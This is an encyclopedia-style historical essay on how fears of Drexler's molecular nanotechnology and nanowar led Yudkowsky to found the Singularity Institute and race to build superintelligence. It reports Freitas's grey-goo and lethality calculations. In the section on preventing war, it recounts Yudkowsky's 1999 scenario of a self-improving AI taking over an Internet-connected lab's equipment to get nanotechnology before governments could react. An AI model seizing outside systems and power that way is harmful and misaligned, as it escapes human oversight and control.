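# Nanotechnology fears and the founding of the Singularity Institute

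## What were molecular nanotechnology and the Singularity Institute?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building objects molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky argued that it was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and that an artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any human therefore had to arrive first.

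In *The Plan to Singularity*, the book-length web document that proposed the Institute, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He set 2010 as the target date for finishing the AI and thought 2005 would be better. The Institute did not build the AI. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and now calls for a complete stop to AI development until researchers can align such a machine with human values, which is nearly the opposite of its founders' original goal.

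### Drexler's proposal

Molecular nanotechnology was the idea of the American engineer Eric Drexler. He introduced it to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which Yudkowsky's Plan misdates to 1984, and worked through the physics and engineering in a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992).

In ordinary chemistry, molecules mixed in a flask drift and collide at random. A chemist can make some reactions far more likely than others by choosing the ingredients, temperature and catalysts, but cannot take hold of one molecule and put it in a particular place. Drexler proposed machines that could do this. A tiny, stiff arm would carry a reactive fragment of a molecule to a chosen point on the object under construction, press it there until a bond formed, and then fetch the next piece. This is called positional assembly because the position of the arm, more than chance collisions, determines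 what gets built.

Drexler's main evidence that molecular machines can build to instructions came from living cells. The ribosome, a structure found in every cell, links amino acids into a protein in the order that a strand of genetic material specifies. Drexler thought engineers could begin with such biological machinery and work towards more versatile devices made of harder materials. In *Nanosystems* he analysed gears, bearings and manipulators made of stiff, diamond-like material, and computers with moving parts a few atoms across. Yudkowsky expected computers with molecular-scale parts, or nanocomputers, to be among the first products of the technology.

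Drexler called the general-purpose builder an assembler. Given raw material, energy and instructions, it would make products specified down to the atom. An assembler is itself an arrangement of atoms, so a sufficiently capable one could follow instructions to make another, and the copy could do the same. A factory of specialised molecular machines could also copy itself if it could make all the parts of a second factory.

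Assemblers that copy themselves would multiply exponentially. If each one built a copy every hour, their number would double every hour, so one assembler would become 1,024 after ten hours, about a million after twenty and about a billion after thirty. A conventional machine that made one assembler an hour would make thirty in thirty hours.

If each assembler weighed a trillionth of a gram, roughly as much as a bacterium, and took an hour to copy itself, the first forty hours would yield only about a gram of them. Ten more hours would bring the total to a kilogram, and another ten to a tonne, half of which would appear in the last hour. If two groups started ten hours apart, the first would have about a thousand times as many machines as the second for as long as both could keep doubling. Neither could do so forever, since the process needs feedstock and power and has to get rid of its heat.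 The one-hour copying time is an assumption too, but slower machines would follow the same pattern over a longer period. At one copy a week, reaching a tonne would take sixty weeks.

The arguments about nanotechnology on the mailing lists of the 1990s concerned Drexler's machines. Much of what laboratories and companies now call nanotechnology is different. Materials scientists use "nano" for particles, tubes, films and coatings with features about the size of a nanometre, which is a billionth of a metre, or the width of a few atoms. They generally make these in bulk, by chemical reaction or by depositing vapour on a surface. The very fine mineral particles in some sunscreens are an example. No mechanical arm puts their molecules in place, and the particles cannot manufacture anything, including copies of themselves.

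Some laboratory work lay between the two. In 1989 researchers at IBM used the needle of a scanning tunnelling microscope to push 35 xenon atoms into the shape of the company's initials, and Yudkowsky counted this among the signs that the field had taken off. It showed that people could position single atoms. But the atoms only rested on a very cold metal surface, and the researchers moved them one at a time with an instrument vastly larger than its product. An assembler would have to be microscopic itself and bond its pieces into working machinery at high speed. Assemblers were still theoretical in 2000, and scientists disagreed about whether they were possible.

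### The founders' vocabulary

The Institute's founders used the word "Singularity" more narrowly than many people do now. The Plan defines it as the technological creation of an intelligence greater than human. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the idea in a 1993 essay, arguing that people could not foresee what would happen once minds cleverer than their own were shaping events. In *Re: What is the singularity?*, a 2001 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky complained that writers had confused this idea with an unrelated one, a curve fitted to world population that reaches infinity in 2029. He wrote that the real meaning was the arrival of minds superior to human ones, and with it "the breakdown of our predictions".

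The Plan also gives a second, more demanding definition of the Singularity, and the founding argument depends on it. Yudkowsky wrote that, as a goal, the Singularity meant the existence of at least one "transhuman", a being above the human level, "with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future." A machine slightly better than people at science would satisfy the first definition, but the second requires one able to protect the world. Yudkowsky defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, because nobody would then be left to try again.

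Yudkowsky planned to reach this goal through a seed AI, a program that would start below human intelligence but could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on past the human level. The Singularity Institute later described this as AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement" in an announcement that the Foresight Institute published as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Yudkowsky thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb and had done well at game-playing and circuit design.

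A seed AI resembles an assembler in that each feeds its output back into the process that made it. However, an assembler's copies are no better than the original, and their number can be calculated by simple doubling once the copying time is known. A seed AI's progress could not be calculated this way, because how much each redesign would help with the next was conjecture. The Plan relies on each redesign helping a great deal.

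The end point of the process was superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human. People on the lists often called such a mind a "Power", a word from Vinge's science fiction. When Yudkowsky wrote of an AI reaching "Power level", he meant one that could rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule, which is well beyond a computer that could pass for an expert.

Another way to get there was uploading, which meant copying a human brain in enough detail that the person's mind could run on a computer, where it might be sped up or enlarged. Some transhumanists preferred this route because the resulting mind would have started out human. Yudkowsky doubted that a mind's starting point mattered much once it had matured, and expected uploading to take decades longer than AI.

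### The mailing lists

Transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome the biological limits of human life, worked out most of these ideas by email. Their main meeting place in the 1990s was the Extropians mailing list, named after "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Subscribers argued about topics including life extension, nanotechnology and AI. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a discussion of Vinge's idea. He asked 34 people for comments, 13 responded, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could then join two weeks of open debate on the Extropians list. Hanson published the exchange as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

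Yudkowsky was among the list's younger regulars. He was born in September 1979 and, by his own account, had known about the possibility of nanotechnology since he was 11. He wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" at 17. In March 1999 he started a smaller, restricted list for people who wanted to act. According to its founding notice, *LIST: Singularitarians*, members wished to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible" and were to discuss specific projects and immediate choices, with no general debate about the future.

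The Plan came out of that effort. Yudkowsky said he decided to write it in the early hours of 28 April 1999, when he thought he saw a complete path from a new programming language to a self-improving AI. He released it on 1 January 2000, when he was 20. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians that the document also included an estimate of the startup cost, and that the target date was 2010, "assuming we get started soon".

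### The founding of the Institute

The Plan called for a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" to pay programmers, receive donations and eventually fund the seed AI. Yudkowsky's best guess was that it would need about $100,000 to begin, with $300,000 available to be sure of lasting three years. He advertised for someone else to lead it. He wrote that he was "extremely reluctant" to be the founder, because he saw his job as building the AI and did not think he had the personality to start an organisation.

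Within seven months, Yudkowsky founded the Institute with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had met on the Extropians list, where both had taken part for several years. The three founders set the Institute up in Atlanta, Georgia, although Yudkowsky had consulted California law when he wrote the Plan. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, still lists 2000 as the organisation's year of formation and Georgia as its legal home.

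Sources give two dates for the founding, 22 July and 27 July 2000, and the evidence for the later date is better. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a Wikipedia article that a blogger reposted, gives 22 July and mentions only Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins as founders. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice began, quotes the Institute's own "About" page, which names all three founders and states that they incorporated it "on July 27th, 2000". The Institute's first tax return narrows the date only to July. However, 22 July was a Saturday, when a state office was unlikely to register a company, while the 27th was a Thursday. The founders may have agreed on something the weekend before, but they incorporated the Institute on 27 July.

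In its history, MIRI describes the original aim as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". The tax return for 2000 gave a slightly different purpose: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's technical term for an AI designed to be benevolent and to stay so.

For its first months, the Institute could not offer donors a tax deduction. Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, announced on 8 April that the Institute had become a public charity and could now accept donations. He signed the message as the Institute's research fellow.

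### Chronology, 1986–2008

Most of the Institute's dates below come from Timelines. The last entry is for a book chapter in which Yudkowsky treated AI itself as a global risk. His Cato Unbound author biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists the chapter.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*. |
| 1992 | Drexler publishes *Nanosystems*. |
| 1993 | Vinge publishes his essay on the coming Singularity. |
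| November 1996 | Yudkowsky writes the first version of "Staring into the Singularity". |
| 1998 | Yudkowsky publishes "Coding a Transhuman AI", his first design for a seed AI. In September the Extropians debate Vinge's idea. |
| March 1999 | Yudkowsky starts the Singularitarian mailing list. |
| 1 January 2000 | Yudkowsky publishes *The Plan to Singularity*. |
| 27 July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins incorporate the Singularity Institute. |
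| 1 September 2000 | Yudkowsky marks large parts of the Plan as obsolete, citing the Institute's formation and a change in his AI strategy. |
| 8 April 2001 | The Institute announces its tax-exempt status. |
| 15 June 2001 | The Institute releases version 1.0 of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. |
| February 2005 | The Institute moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. |
| May 2006 | The first Singularity Summit, a public conference on the subject, takes place at Stanford University. |
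| 2008 | Oxford University Press publishes *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with Yudkowsky's chapter "AI as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". |

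## Why did people think nanotechnology could destroy the world?

People who feared Drexler's machines had two disasters in mind. In one, self-copying machines would escape by accident and consume the biosphere. In the other, countries armed with such machines would go to war. The accident scenario became the famous one, but the fear of war mattered far more to the founding of the Singularity Institute.

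### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that were tougher than real ones and could eat almost anything. He warned that they could blow about like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Enthusiasts called this the grey goo problem. Drexler thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to start it.

Fourteen years later Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out how fast it could happen. Freitas wrote in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) that no systematic assessment existed before his.

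He began with the simplest machine that he thought could do the job. It had two robot arms, a small computer and about 70 million atoms, and he estimated that it would need at least 100 seconds to build a copy of itself. The fastest-growing bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. If every new part starts work as soon as it is ready, the total mass M of the machines after a time t is

M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the copying time. Freitas put the weight of all living things at about 5 trillion tonnes. Roughly 23% of that is carbon, the machines' main ingredient, so the process would end with a little over a trillion tonnes of machines. Getting there from a single machine takes about 76 copying times, which at 100 seconds each is just over two hours.

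That figure assumes the machines always have food within reach, but they would have to travel to find it. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, or 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced ones. A laboratory accident would have only one starting point, but an attacker could create many by scattering machines from aircraft.

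Heat set a tighter limit. Drexler had estimated that making a kilogram of carbon-rich product would release about 100 megajoules, roughly five times what a kilogram of wood releases when it burns. Machines that worked too fast would boil or burn the material they were consuming. The Earth radiates heat into space faster as it warms, so each temperature sets a maximum rate at which the machines could copy themselves. Freitas calculated that they would need 20 months to finish if they warmed the planet by 4°C, which he took to be about the smallest rise that climate scientists would notice immediately. They would need about seven months if they raised the average surface temperature to 27°C, 19 degrees above the starting point in his model.

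Freitas concluded that people would have time to respond if they kept a proper watch. He wanted satellites to look for unexplained hot spots, a research programme on defences, and an immediate moratorium on building artificial organisms that could forage for themselves. But the seven months would start only when there were 50 million tonnes of the machines, the point at which heat would begin to slow them. By Freitas's formula, they could reach that mass in under two hours if they spread quickly enough.

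One of Freitas's cases gave much less warning. He considered a machine that floated in the air, ran on sunlight and was made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which it could take from the atmosphere. It would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Its descendants would block 1% of the world's sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days, so an alarm that went off at 1% would leave about three and a half hours. Freitas thought better dust monitors could raise the alarm sooner.

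Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, admired these calculations but rejected the conclusion. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that the 20-month case made sense only if people noticed nothing but the temperature, when they would also notice the loss of New York. He also objected to the 100-megajoule figure, because Drexler had meant it for designs that did not prioritize saving energy, and plants already need only 38. At 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. In a second message, Finney was more sceptical of the danger and doubted that anyone could build the airborne machine from only four elements.

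Finney's best objection was that finding the machines would not stop them. Freitas had proposed a billion trillion microscopic robots that would protect all plants and animals by inspecting every one of their cells about once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone built such a system. Freitas later allowed for some of this difficulty in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), where he and Ralph Merkle wrote that defences should be feasible but would take "significant effort to develop and deploy".

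Freitas had a stronger argument against an accident. A machine that could digest every kind of living thing would be very hard to design, so he thought it highly unlikely that anyone would make one by mistake. His argument did not rule out someone making one on purpose.

### Gubrud's case for war

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, set out the argument that nanotechnology could lead to war in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He worried about how many ordinary weapons countries could make, and how quickly. He had little interest in exotic weapons. He thought someone could probably make a germ that killed only people with certain genes, but it would endanger its makers and be no use against an enemy whose machines did the fighting.

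Gubrud supposed that the first machines might copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes. They could multiply for a few hours until they ran short of materials or energy, then build weapons factories, which would build the weapons. The whole process might take a day. At that rate, a country that started an hour late would face sixteen times as many machines as it had. Gubrud thought that even a lead of a few to one might guarantee the success of a surprise attack, so no government could safely wait to see what its rivals were doing.

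Freitas's figures suggest a limit on this. At 100 megajoules a kilogram, making a million tonnes of weapons in a day would take more than a tenth of the power humanity was using in 2000, and making ten million tonnes would take more than all of it. The machines could also build new power plants, but that would take time and land. Still, a country that could add a million tonnes of weapons to its arsenal every day, about the weight of ten of the largest aircraft carriers, would alarm its neighbours.

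Gubrud expected several states to get the technology at about the same time, and thought it unlikely that one would get far enough ahead to disarm the others. Research was going on all over the world, and he expected the cost of developing the technology to fall steeply, so countries that could not afford a crash programme would succeed soon after those that could. The leader would have a few years at most to use its advantage. Its rivals would still have nuclear weapons during that time, and Gubrud doubted that a democratic government would attack a large country without provocation.

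In the usual account, nuclear weapons had kept the peace between the superpowers because neither side could attack without being destroyed in return, a situation strategists call mutually assured destruction. Gubrud described several ways nanotechnology might end it. Tiny sensors spread through the oceans could find missile submarines. Insect-sized machines could sneak into another country and disable its missiles. Cheap interceptors could shoot down many of the remaining missiles, and assemblers could dig deep shelters for a whole population within days. A government that saw a rival doing these things might attack while its own missiles still worked. It might also build more missiles, and Gubrud could imagine arsenals of millions of warheads.

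He also expected warning times to shrink. Rival machines would fill the same seas and orbits, and as their numbers grew, each would be closer to its nearest enemy. Both sides would know that an attack everywhere at once could destroy much of the opposing force before any order to fire back arrived, since no signal travels faster than light.

Gubrud argued that local production would replace world trade, which would put people out of work and remove one of the main reasons for governments to keep the peace. He also expected the ocean floor, Antarctica and space to become worth owning, which would give countries something to fight over. Tom McCarthy's essay *Molecular Nanotechnology and the World System*, which Yudkowsky's Plan cites alongside Gubrud's paper, also started from the premise that the technology would create wealth. In March 2000 the Institute for Global Futures Research complained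 on a mailing list that much of McCarthy's reasoning depended on this premise, and that he kept writing that nanotechnology "will" do things for which he had no overwhelming evidence. Such wealth could make war more or less likely, because a country that can make whatever it needs from local materials loses less when trade stops but also has less reason to seize its neighbours' goods.

Gubrud's best evidence came from the early Cold War. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and 13 years later the two superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba. The Soviet commander there had standing orders to use tactical nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. Gubrud concluded that the most dangerous time was when the weapons were new and changing fast, and he expected nanotechnology to change much faster. He added that a disaster with some chance of happening each year will probably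 happen eventually. A yearly risk of 1% becomes a 63% risk over a century.

Gubrud wrote that advanced artificial intelligence could produce "essentially the same dilemmas" even if assemblers turned out to be impossible. People had limited the pace of the Cold War because they got tired, made mistakes and resisted being sent to war. Machines that could replace human brains in factories and armies would remove those limits. A fully automated factory could in principle build another one, though more slowly than an assembler could copy itself. He thought the worst case might be for both technologies to arrive together.

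As a remedy, he wanted a treaty against weapons in space, continued nuclear disarmament, and agreements that let countries inspect one another for signs of a build-up. In the long run he saw no way to avoid war except an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime". Traditional arms control, which limits the number of weapons, would be a poor fit. The physicist Jürgen Altmann wrote in a 2006 book that making almost unlimited weapons at little cost "would contradict the very idea of quantitative arms control". Airminded's *The nanobot will always get through* (2007) reproduces the passage.

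Gubrud's reasons support the tentative claims in the body of his paper, but not its more certain conclusion. He first wrote that a confrontation "could be unstable" and that it "might be impossible" to stop an arms race from turning into a war. He even thought that nuclear weapons made with nanotechnology should be enough to deter an attack, though he was unsure whether they would be. But he concluded that "deterrence will become obsolete".

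### Yudkowsky's move from goo to nanowar

In a 1997 message, Yudkowsky wrote that giving nanotechnology to all governments was "simple suicide" and that "soon there will be a very short war". On 5 January 1999 he told the Extropians that the two most probable ways for nanotechnology to kill everyone were grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by a nanotechnology threat. He expected grey goo to come from someone misusing naively published research more than from a laboratory accident. He thought Drexler's proposed active shields might cope with malfunctioning assemblers, but that "military red goo", or replicators designed as weapons, would beat the shields every time.

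In the same message he called Gubrud's paper "the only halfway sane analysis I've seen" and compared nanotechnology with nuclear weapons. He wrote that nanotechnology was far more destructive and better suited to a first strike, that countries could develop it with less visible preparation, and that whoever used it had more to gain. He argued that mutually assured destruction would therefore fail and that nuclear powers that felt threatened might strike first, and he concluded that "the world will blow up."

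Gubrud's paper compares a first strike using nanotechnology with a nuclear one. A country that strikes first with nuclear missiles risks retaliation from submarines it missed, whereas tiny machines might find and disable the submarines too. A nuclear attack also leaves ruins and fallout, but a country with a big enough lead in nanotechnology might disarm its rivals with few casualties and keep what it won.

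The claim about destructive power was more speculative, because nobody had designed the weapons. Later that month, when another subscriber argued that nanotechnology would produce weapons weaker than existing ones, Yudkowsky replied that an attacker could use it to make fusion bombs. He added that such bombs would also work against active shields, and that nanowar favoured the attacker even more than nuclear war did.

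By August he had a more definite scenario for how the trouble would start. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, he supposed that a company such as Zyvex succeeded and the US government confiscated its work. The government would then conquer the world or keep the secret, or the secret would leak and somebody would try a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He was unsure how events would unfold, but thought they would end in either a dictatorship or a nanowar.

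Yudkowsky stopped worrying about grey goo in November. Another subscriber, Spike Jones, asked whether he thought nanotechnology would get out of control and turn everyone into goo. On the 27th Yudkowsky answered, "I'm not worried about grey goo." He wrote that any "half-sane designer" could make systems that were not vulnerable to it. He was worried instead about nanowar. He had just read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, about the start of the First World War, and was partway through a history of Nazi Germany. The books had made him more certain that countries would develop nanotechnology weapons and then use them, because real wars "are fought with every possible tool".

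Yudkowsky's reading of history was too sweeping. Britain, Germany and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but their armies did not use it on one another, partly because they feared retaliation. This suggests that countries can hold back even in a total war when they expect an enemy to hit back just as hard. Yudkowsky's argument therefore still depended on Gubrud's claim that nanotechnology would make retaliation unreliable.

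The change mattered because careful engineers might prevent an accident but not a war between governments. The Plan, which appeared five weeks later, treats war as the main danger. Yudkowsky wrote there that the prospect of military nanotechnology had shown him why the Cold War never turned nuclear. In his view, nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made war unlikely, and nanoweapons lacked them. In March 2000, when he said that preventing nanowar was hopeless in the long run, a subscriber called Zero Powers asked why mutually assured destruction would not work as it had before.

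The Molecular Manufacturing Shortcut Group, a branch of the National Space Society, also made this argument in its January 1999 newsletter. It warned of a race to develop such weapons and said that a country facing an implacable enemy should be expected to launch a nuclear first strike to stop the enemy from developing them.

### Bill Joy's warning

The fear reached a much wider audience in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because all three might produce things that could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought that knowledge alone might be enough to make weapons with these technologies, while nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. He called on researchers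 to give up the most dangerous work.

Gubrud had worried about rival states, but Joy worried at least as much about individuals. He warned of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* opens with that line and urges arms-control negotiators to take up the subject. Joy's essay also influenced people inside the field, including Freitas, who cited it on his first page as one of the recent discussions that made his calculations necessary.

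Joy's essay shows how far the worry had spread by the time the founders incorporated the Institute that July. It does not strengthen the argument about war, because Joy drew on Drexler and other writers whom mailing list members already knew, and his concern about lone attackers was separate from that argument.

### Would a nanotechnology war kill everyone?

Even if Gubrud was right that armed peace would break down, this would not necessarily kill everyone, and he did not try to prove that it would. He predicted a world war that was "inhumanly fast and enormously destructive", but in some of his scenarios one side disarms the other with few casualties, or most people survive in shelters. The most direct route to extinction he described was radioactive contamination. Radiation damages molecular machines, so countries might build weapons that contaminate whole regions to stop them, which would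 also kill whatever lived there.

Yudkowsky wrote in the Plan that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos", and that he could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what it could do at each one. He thought it likely that most people would die, but described the chance that everyone would die only as "a significant probability" and gave no figure.

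Self-copying weapons are the most plausible way for a war to kill everyone, because they could keep spreading after the governments that released them were gone. Freitas calculated in his paper that about 42 grams of microscopic machines could kill a 70-kilogram person in one second by drilling through the body. Killing six billion people this way would take roughly 250,000 tonnes, which is half of one per cent of the mass at which waste heat would start to slow the copying. The heat limit that made grey goo look manageable would therefore do little to stop a weapon aimed only at people. But Freitas also found that if machines patrolling the body could detect an intrusion of a single milligram, an attack of that size would take about 60 years to kill. Protection would depend on whether such defences existed before the weapons did and could survive a war, and nobody had shown whether they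 would.

Some people might also escape. Billy Brown, who argued with Yudkowsky about this on the Extropians list in January 1999, thought they would have to move into space or live very deep underground. Gubrud considered escape into space a fantasy in the near term, because trying to claim space would start a war in which the settlers might be the first targets. But he accepted that distant settlements would eventually be safer from a surprise attack.

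A nuclear war that began before anyone had working nanoweapons would probably leave survivors, as Yudkowsky believed. Brown thought it would return industry to its pre-Second World War state for a couple of decades. Yudkowsky estimated in the Plan that the setback would last ten to fifty years, after which humanity would be "in pretty much the same situation". The survivors would have to develop nanotechnology again and face the same risk of war. If each attempt carried a one-in-five chance of extinction, for instance, the total chance over three attempts would be almost one in two.

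## Why did the danger seem to require superintelligence first?

Yudkowsky thought the only way out of this cycle of war and recovery was to create a superintelligence before anyone had nanotechnology weapons. In his 2008 essay *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalled listening in 1997 or 1998 to fellow enthusiasts who thought nanotechnology would be easy to defend against, and realising for the first time that humanity might not survive it. He then decided to develop AI at full speed so that it would arrive first. This was what he had been planning to do anyway, "but now, with a different reason."

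The argument could be sound, but Yudkowsky had a motive to accept it because it supported his existing plan. He later wrote that his mind had "found reasons to keep" his old ideas when the new danger should have made him rethink them.

### The steps of the argument

The Plan gives the reasoning in its opening section and an appendix. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Nobody can suppress nanotechnology or AI for long.
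2. If progress continues at its current rate, nanotechnology will arrive before AI.
3. The first important uses of nanotechnology will be weapons, and the war that follows could kill everyone.
4. A superintelligence that arrived first could prevent the war.
5. People can speed up AI enough for it to arrive first, and they cannot do this for the other routes to a superhuman mind.
6. Therefore anyone who wants humanity to survive should speed up AI.

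Yudkowsky was most certain that nobody could hold the technologies back. In March 1999 he put the chance of a world with neither nanotechnology nor a Power "as close to zero as makes no difference". That October a subscriber named Xiaoguang Li summarised the case for racing. Yudkowsky accepted the summary and added that profit, idealism and general technical progress were pushing both inventions forward, and that each would get easier until one person could build it alone. "We can't slow down," he wrote. The Plan also says that if the United States restricted AI research, the programmers could move to Australia or China.

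These reasons concern the long run, whereas the race was about the next ten or twenty years. Even if governments could not stop nanotechnology permanently, they might have slowed it down. On Yudkowsky's dates, delaying nanotechnology by ten years would have helped as much as developing AI ten years sooner. He wrote that he would be "overjoyed" to have until 2020, but he did not think anyone could count on having that long.

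Yudkowsky's claim about weapons was extreme at first. In January 1999 he predicted that the first applications of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive". The Plan argues that weapons would come early because medical machines have to work inside a living body, a far more advanced task than attacking things in the open. Yudkowsky also expected powerful organisations to develop military uses as fast as they could, keep the technology from everyone else, and use it for blackmail or attack, while individuals tried to hack into these organisations or seize control of them.

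"Entirely" was too strong even by his own account, because the Plan lists nanocomputers among the likely first products. But the argument only requires weapons to come before a working defence, not before every other product.

In a message from August 1999, Yudkowsky described how a superintelligence would prevent the war. He was disagreeing with another subscriber, Eugene Leitl, who had written that reaching the Singularity would mean crossing "a sea of turmoil". Yudkowsky wrote that, given a worldwide computer network, the code for a seed AI, and a poorly secured Zyvex laboratory connected to the Internet, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic." He added, "Or at least that's the idea." The AI would apparently improve itself, take over the laboratory's equipment and have nanotechnology before any government did.

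Yudkowsky thought the equipment was already nearly good enough. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes an essay that Yudkowsky last revised when he was about twenty. In it, he noted that laboratories could make any sequence of DNA and turn it into the corresponding protein. He wrote that if someone could send back 100 kilobytes of information from the future, it could describe a protein that would build a device that "would give us nanotechnology overnight". On this view, the main thing missing was knowledge, which a superintelligence might be able to work out.

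This helps explain why Yudkowsky cared so much about whether superintelligence or nanotechnology came first. Since he expected active shields to fail, a superintelligence that arrived after nanotechnological weapons might have had to defend the world at a disadvantage, while one that arrived earlier could stop anyone from building them. But this would work only if a program could go from below human intelligence to mastery of molecular engineering faster than governments could respond, and no existing program had done anything close to that.

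Finally, Yudkowsky argued that AI was "easy" to invest in because programmers needed little besides computers, volunteers could share the work over the Internet, and the Web had shown how fast a new industry could grow. But he also wrote that a transhuman AI would take "more genius than any single breakthrough in human history", and hiring more programmers could not guarantee when such a discovery would come. Yudkowsky answered that the ideas already in his design for a seed AI should be enough.

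Faster AI research might also have brought nanotechnology closer. The Plan's early AI programs were supposed to make software cheaper to write, and designers of molecular machines would need a lot of software. Yudkowsky said he could not estimate how long that software would take to write.

### CRNS time

Yudkowsky compared the technologies using what he called CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity". A technology's CRNS date is when it would arrive if work on it continued at the present pace and no rival technology changed the situation first. The date for uploading, for instance, assumes that nobody has Drexler's machines to help with it.

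He gave single dates for the other technologies but a range for nanotechnology. He thought there was a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and an even chance by 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 "or earlier".

| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier (at first 2012) |
| Adults with brains re-engineered to make them more rational | 2015 |
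| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People with brains modified in childhood begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

The table puts AI ten years behind nanotechnology. Researchers starting in January 2000 would have had twenty years' work to do at the normal pace. They would have had to work twice as fast to finish by 2010, the Plan's target date, and four times as fast to finish by the start of 2005.

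The spread of his dates for nanotechnology shows why he preferred 2005. If nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010, an AI finished at the end of that year would be too late about half the time. The Plan describes 2010 as giving "a good chance" of winning, which is generous. If half of the 35% outside his 65% range fell on the early side, his first estimate implied a 17.5% chance of nanotechnology before 2007. Moving the whole curve two years earlier, to match the new midpoint, gives the same chance before 2005, so an AI finished at the start of 2005 would arrive first about five times in six.

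Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology. Finishing it by 2010 would have meant doing forty years' work in ten, four times the normal pace. AI needed the same speed-up to be ready by 2005, but Yudkowsky called this "basically impossible" for uploading and merely "damned tenuous" for AI. He believed uploading was much harder to accelerate because it needed both extremely advanced nanotechnology and a detailed science of the mind. In October 1999 he wrote that by the time any technology could upload a person, it would have been able to destroy the planet or build an AI for at least five years, at the pace of the Internet industry.

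The ten-year gap measures how much faster AI research had to go to win the race. It is not the time that humanity would have had to survive with nanotechnology weapons and no superintelligence, because the 2020 date for AI was based on ordinary computers. If nanotechnology had arrived in 2010 and nanocomputers had followed quickly, AI might have taken much less than another ten years. The danger after losing the race would have depended on how long people took to get from the first weapons to an AI running on the new hardware.

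### Where the dates came from

Yudkowsky's estimate of when nanotechnology would arrive started from a 1995 article in *Wired*, which he said had quoted Drexler as expecting the technology in 2015. He turned this into a range by "interpolating the expert guesses" and adjusting for what had happened since, and he imagined that Drexler would draw a similar curve. He moved the midpoint to 2010 because of a series of reported breakthroughs and large investments. He called his other dates "best guesses" and said he might explain some day where he got them.

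Drexler had already pointed to 2015 in a 1993 issue of *Wired*. According to Elon University's database of such predictions, he wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to the size of molecules and a million supercomputers of the day would fit in a pocket. He added that detailed studies already showed how to make such devices with molecules as building blocks.

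A trend in the size of computer parts is weak evidence about when assemblers will arrive. Chip-makers shrink their components by printing finer patterns on silicon, and they could keep doing this for decades without making a machine that picks up a molecule and bonds it to another. Drexler knew that such dates were uncertain. When Senator Al Gore asked him at a hearing in 1992 what the field might achieve by 2010, he replied that he could calculate how molecular machines would behave but not how fast a research programme would progress. He said his usual answer was that large-scale applications within fifteen years would not be surprising.

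Yudkowsky made a bolder prediction in an essay quoted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He wrote that he believed Drexler was by then saying 2013, and that his own guess was "no later than 2010". He mainly cited two recent developments. Researchers had used a fine probe to form a chemical bond between atoms, and others had made "artificial atoms", which he called the surest sign that nanotechnology was close.

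An artificial atom is a speck of material that confines electrons so that they behave somewhat as they do in a real atom. It has interesting electrical properties but does not help anyone position molecules. The bonding experiment was more relevant to assemblers, but researchers had done it with a laboratory instrument, one bond at a time. To infer a date of 2010 from that experiment, Yudkowsky would have needed to know roughly how many steps remained and how long each would take.

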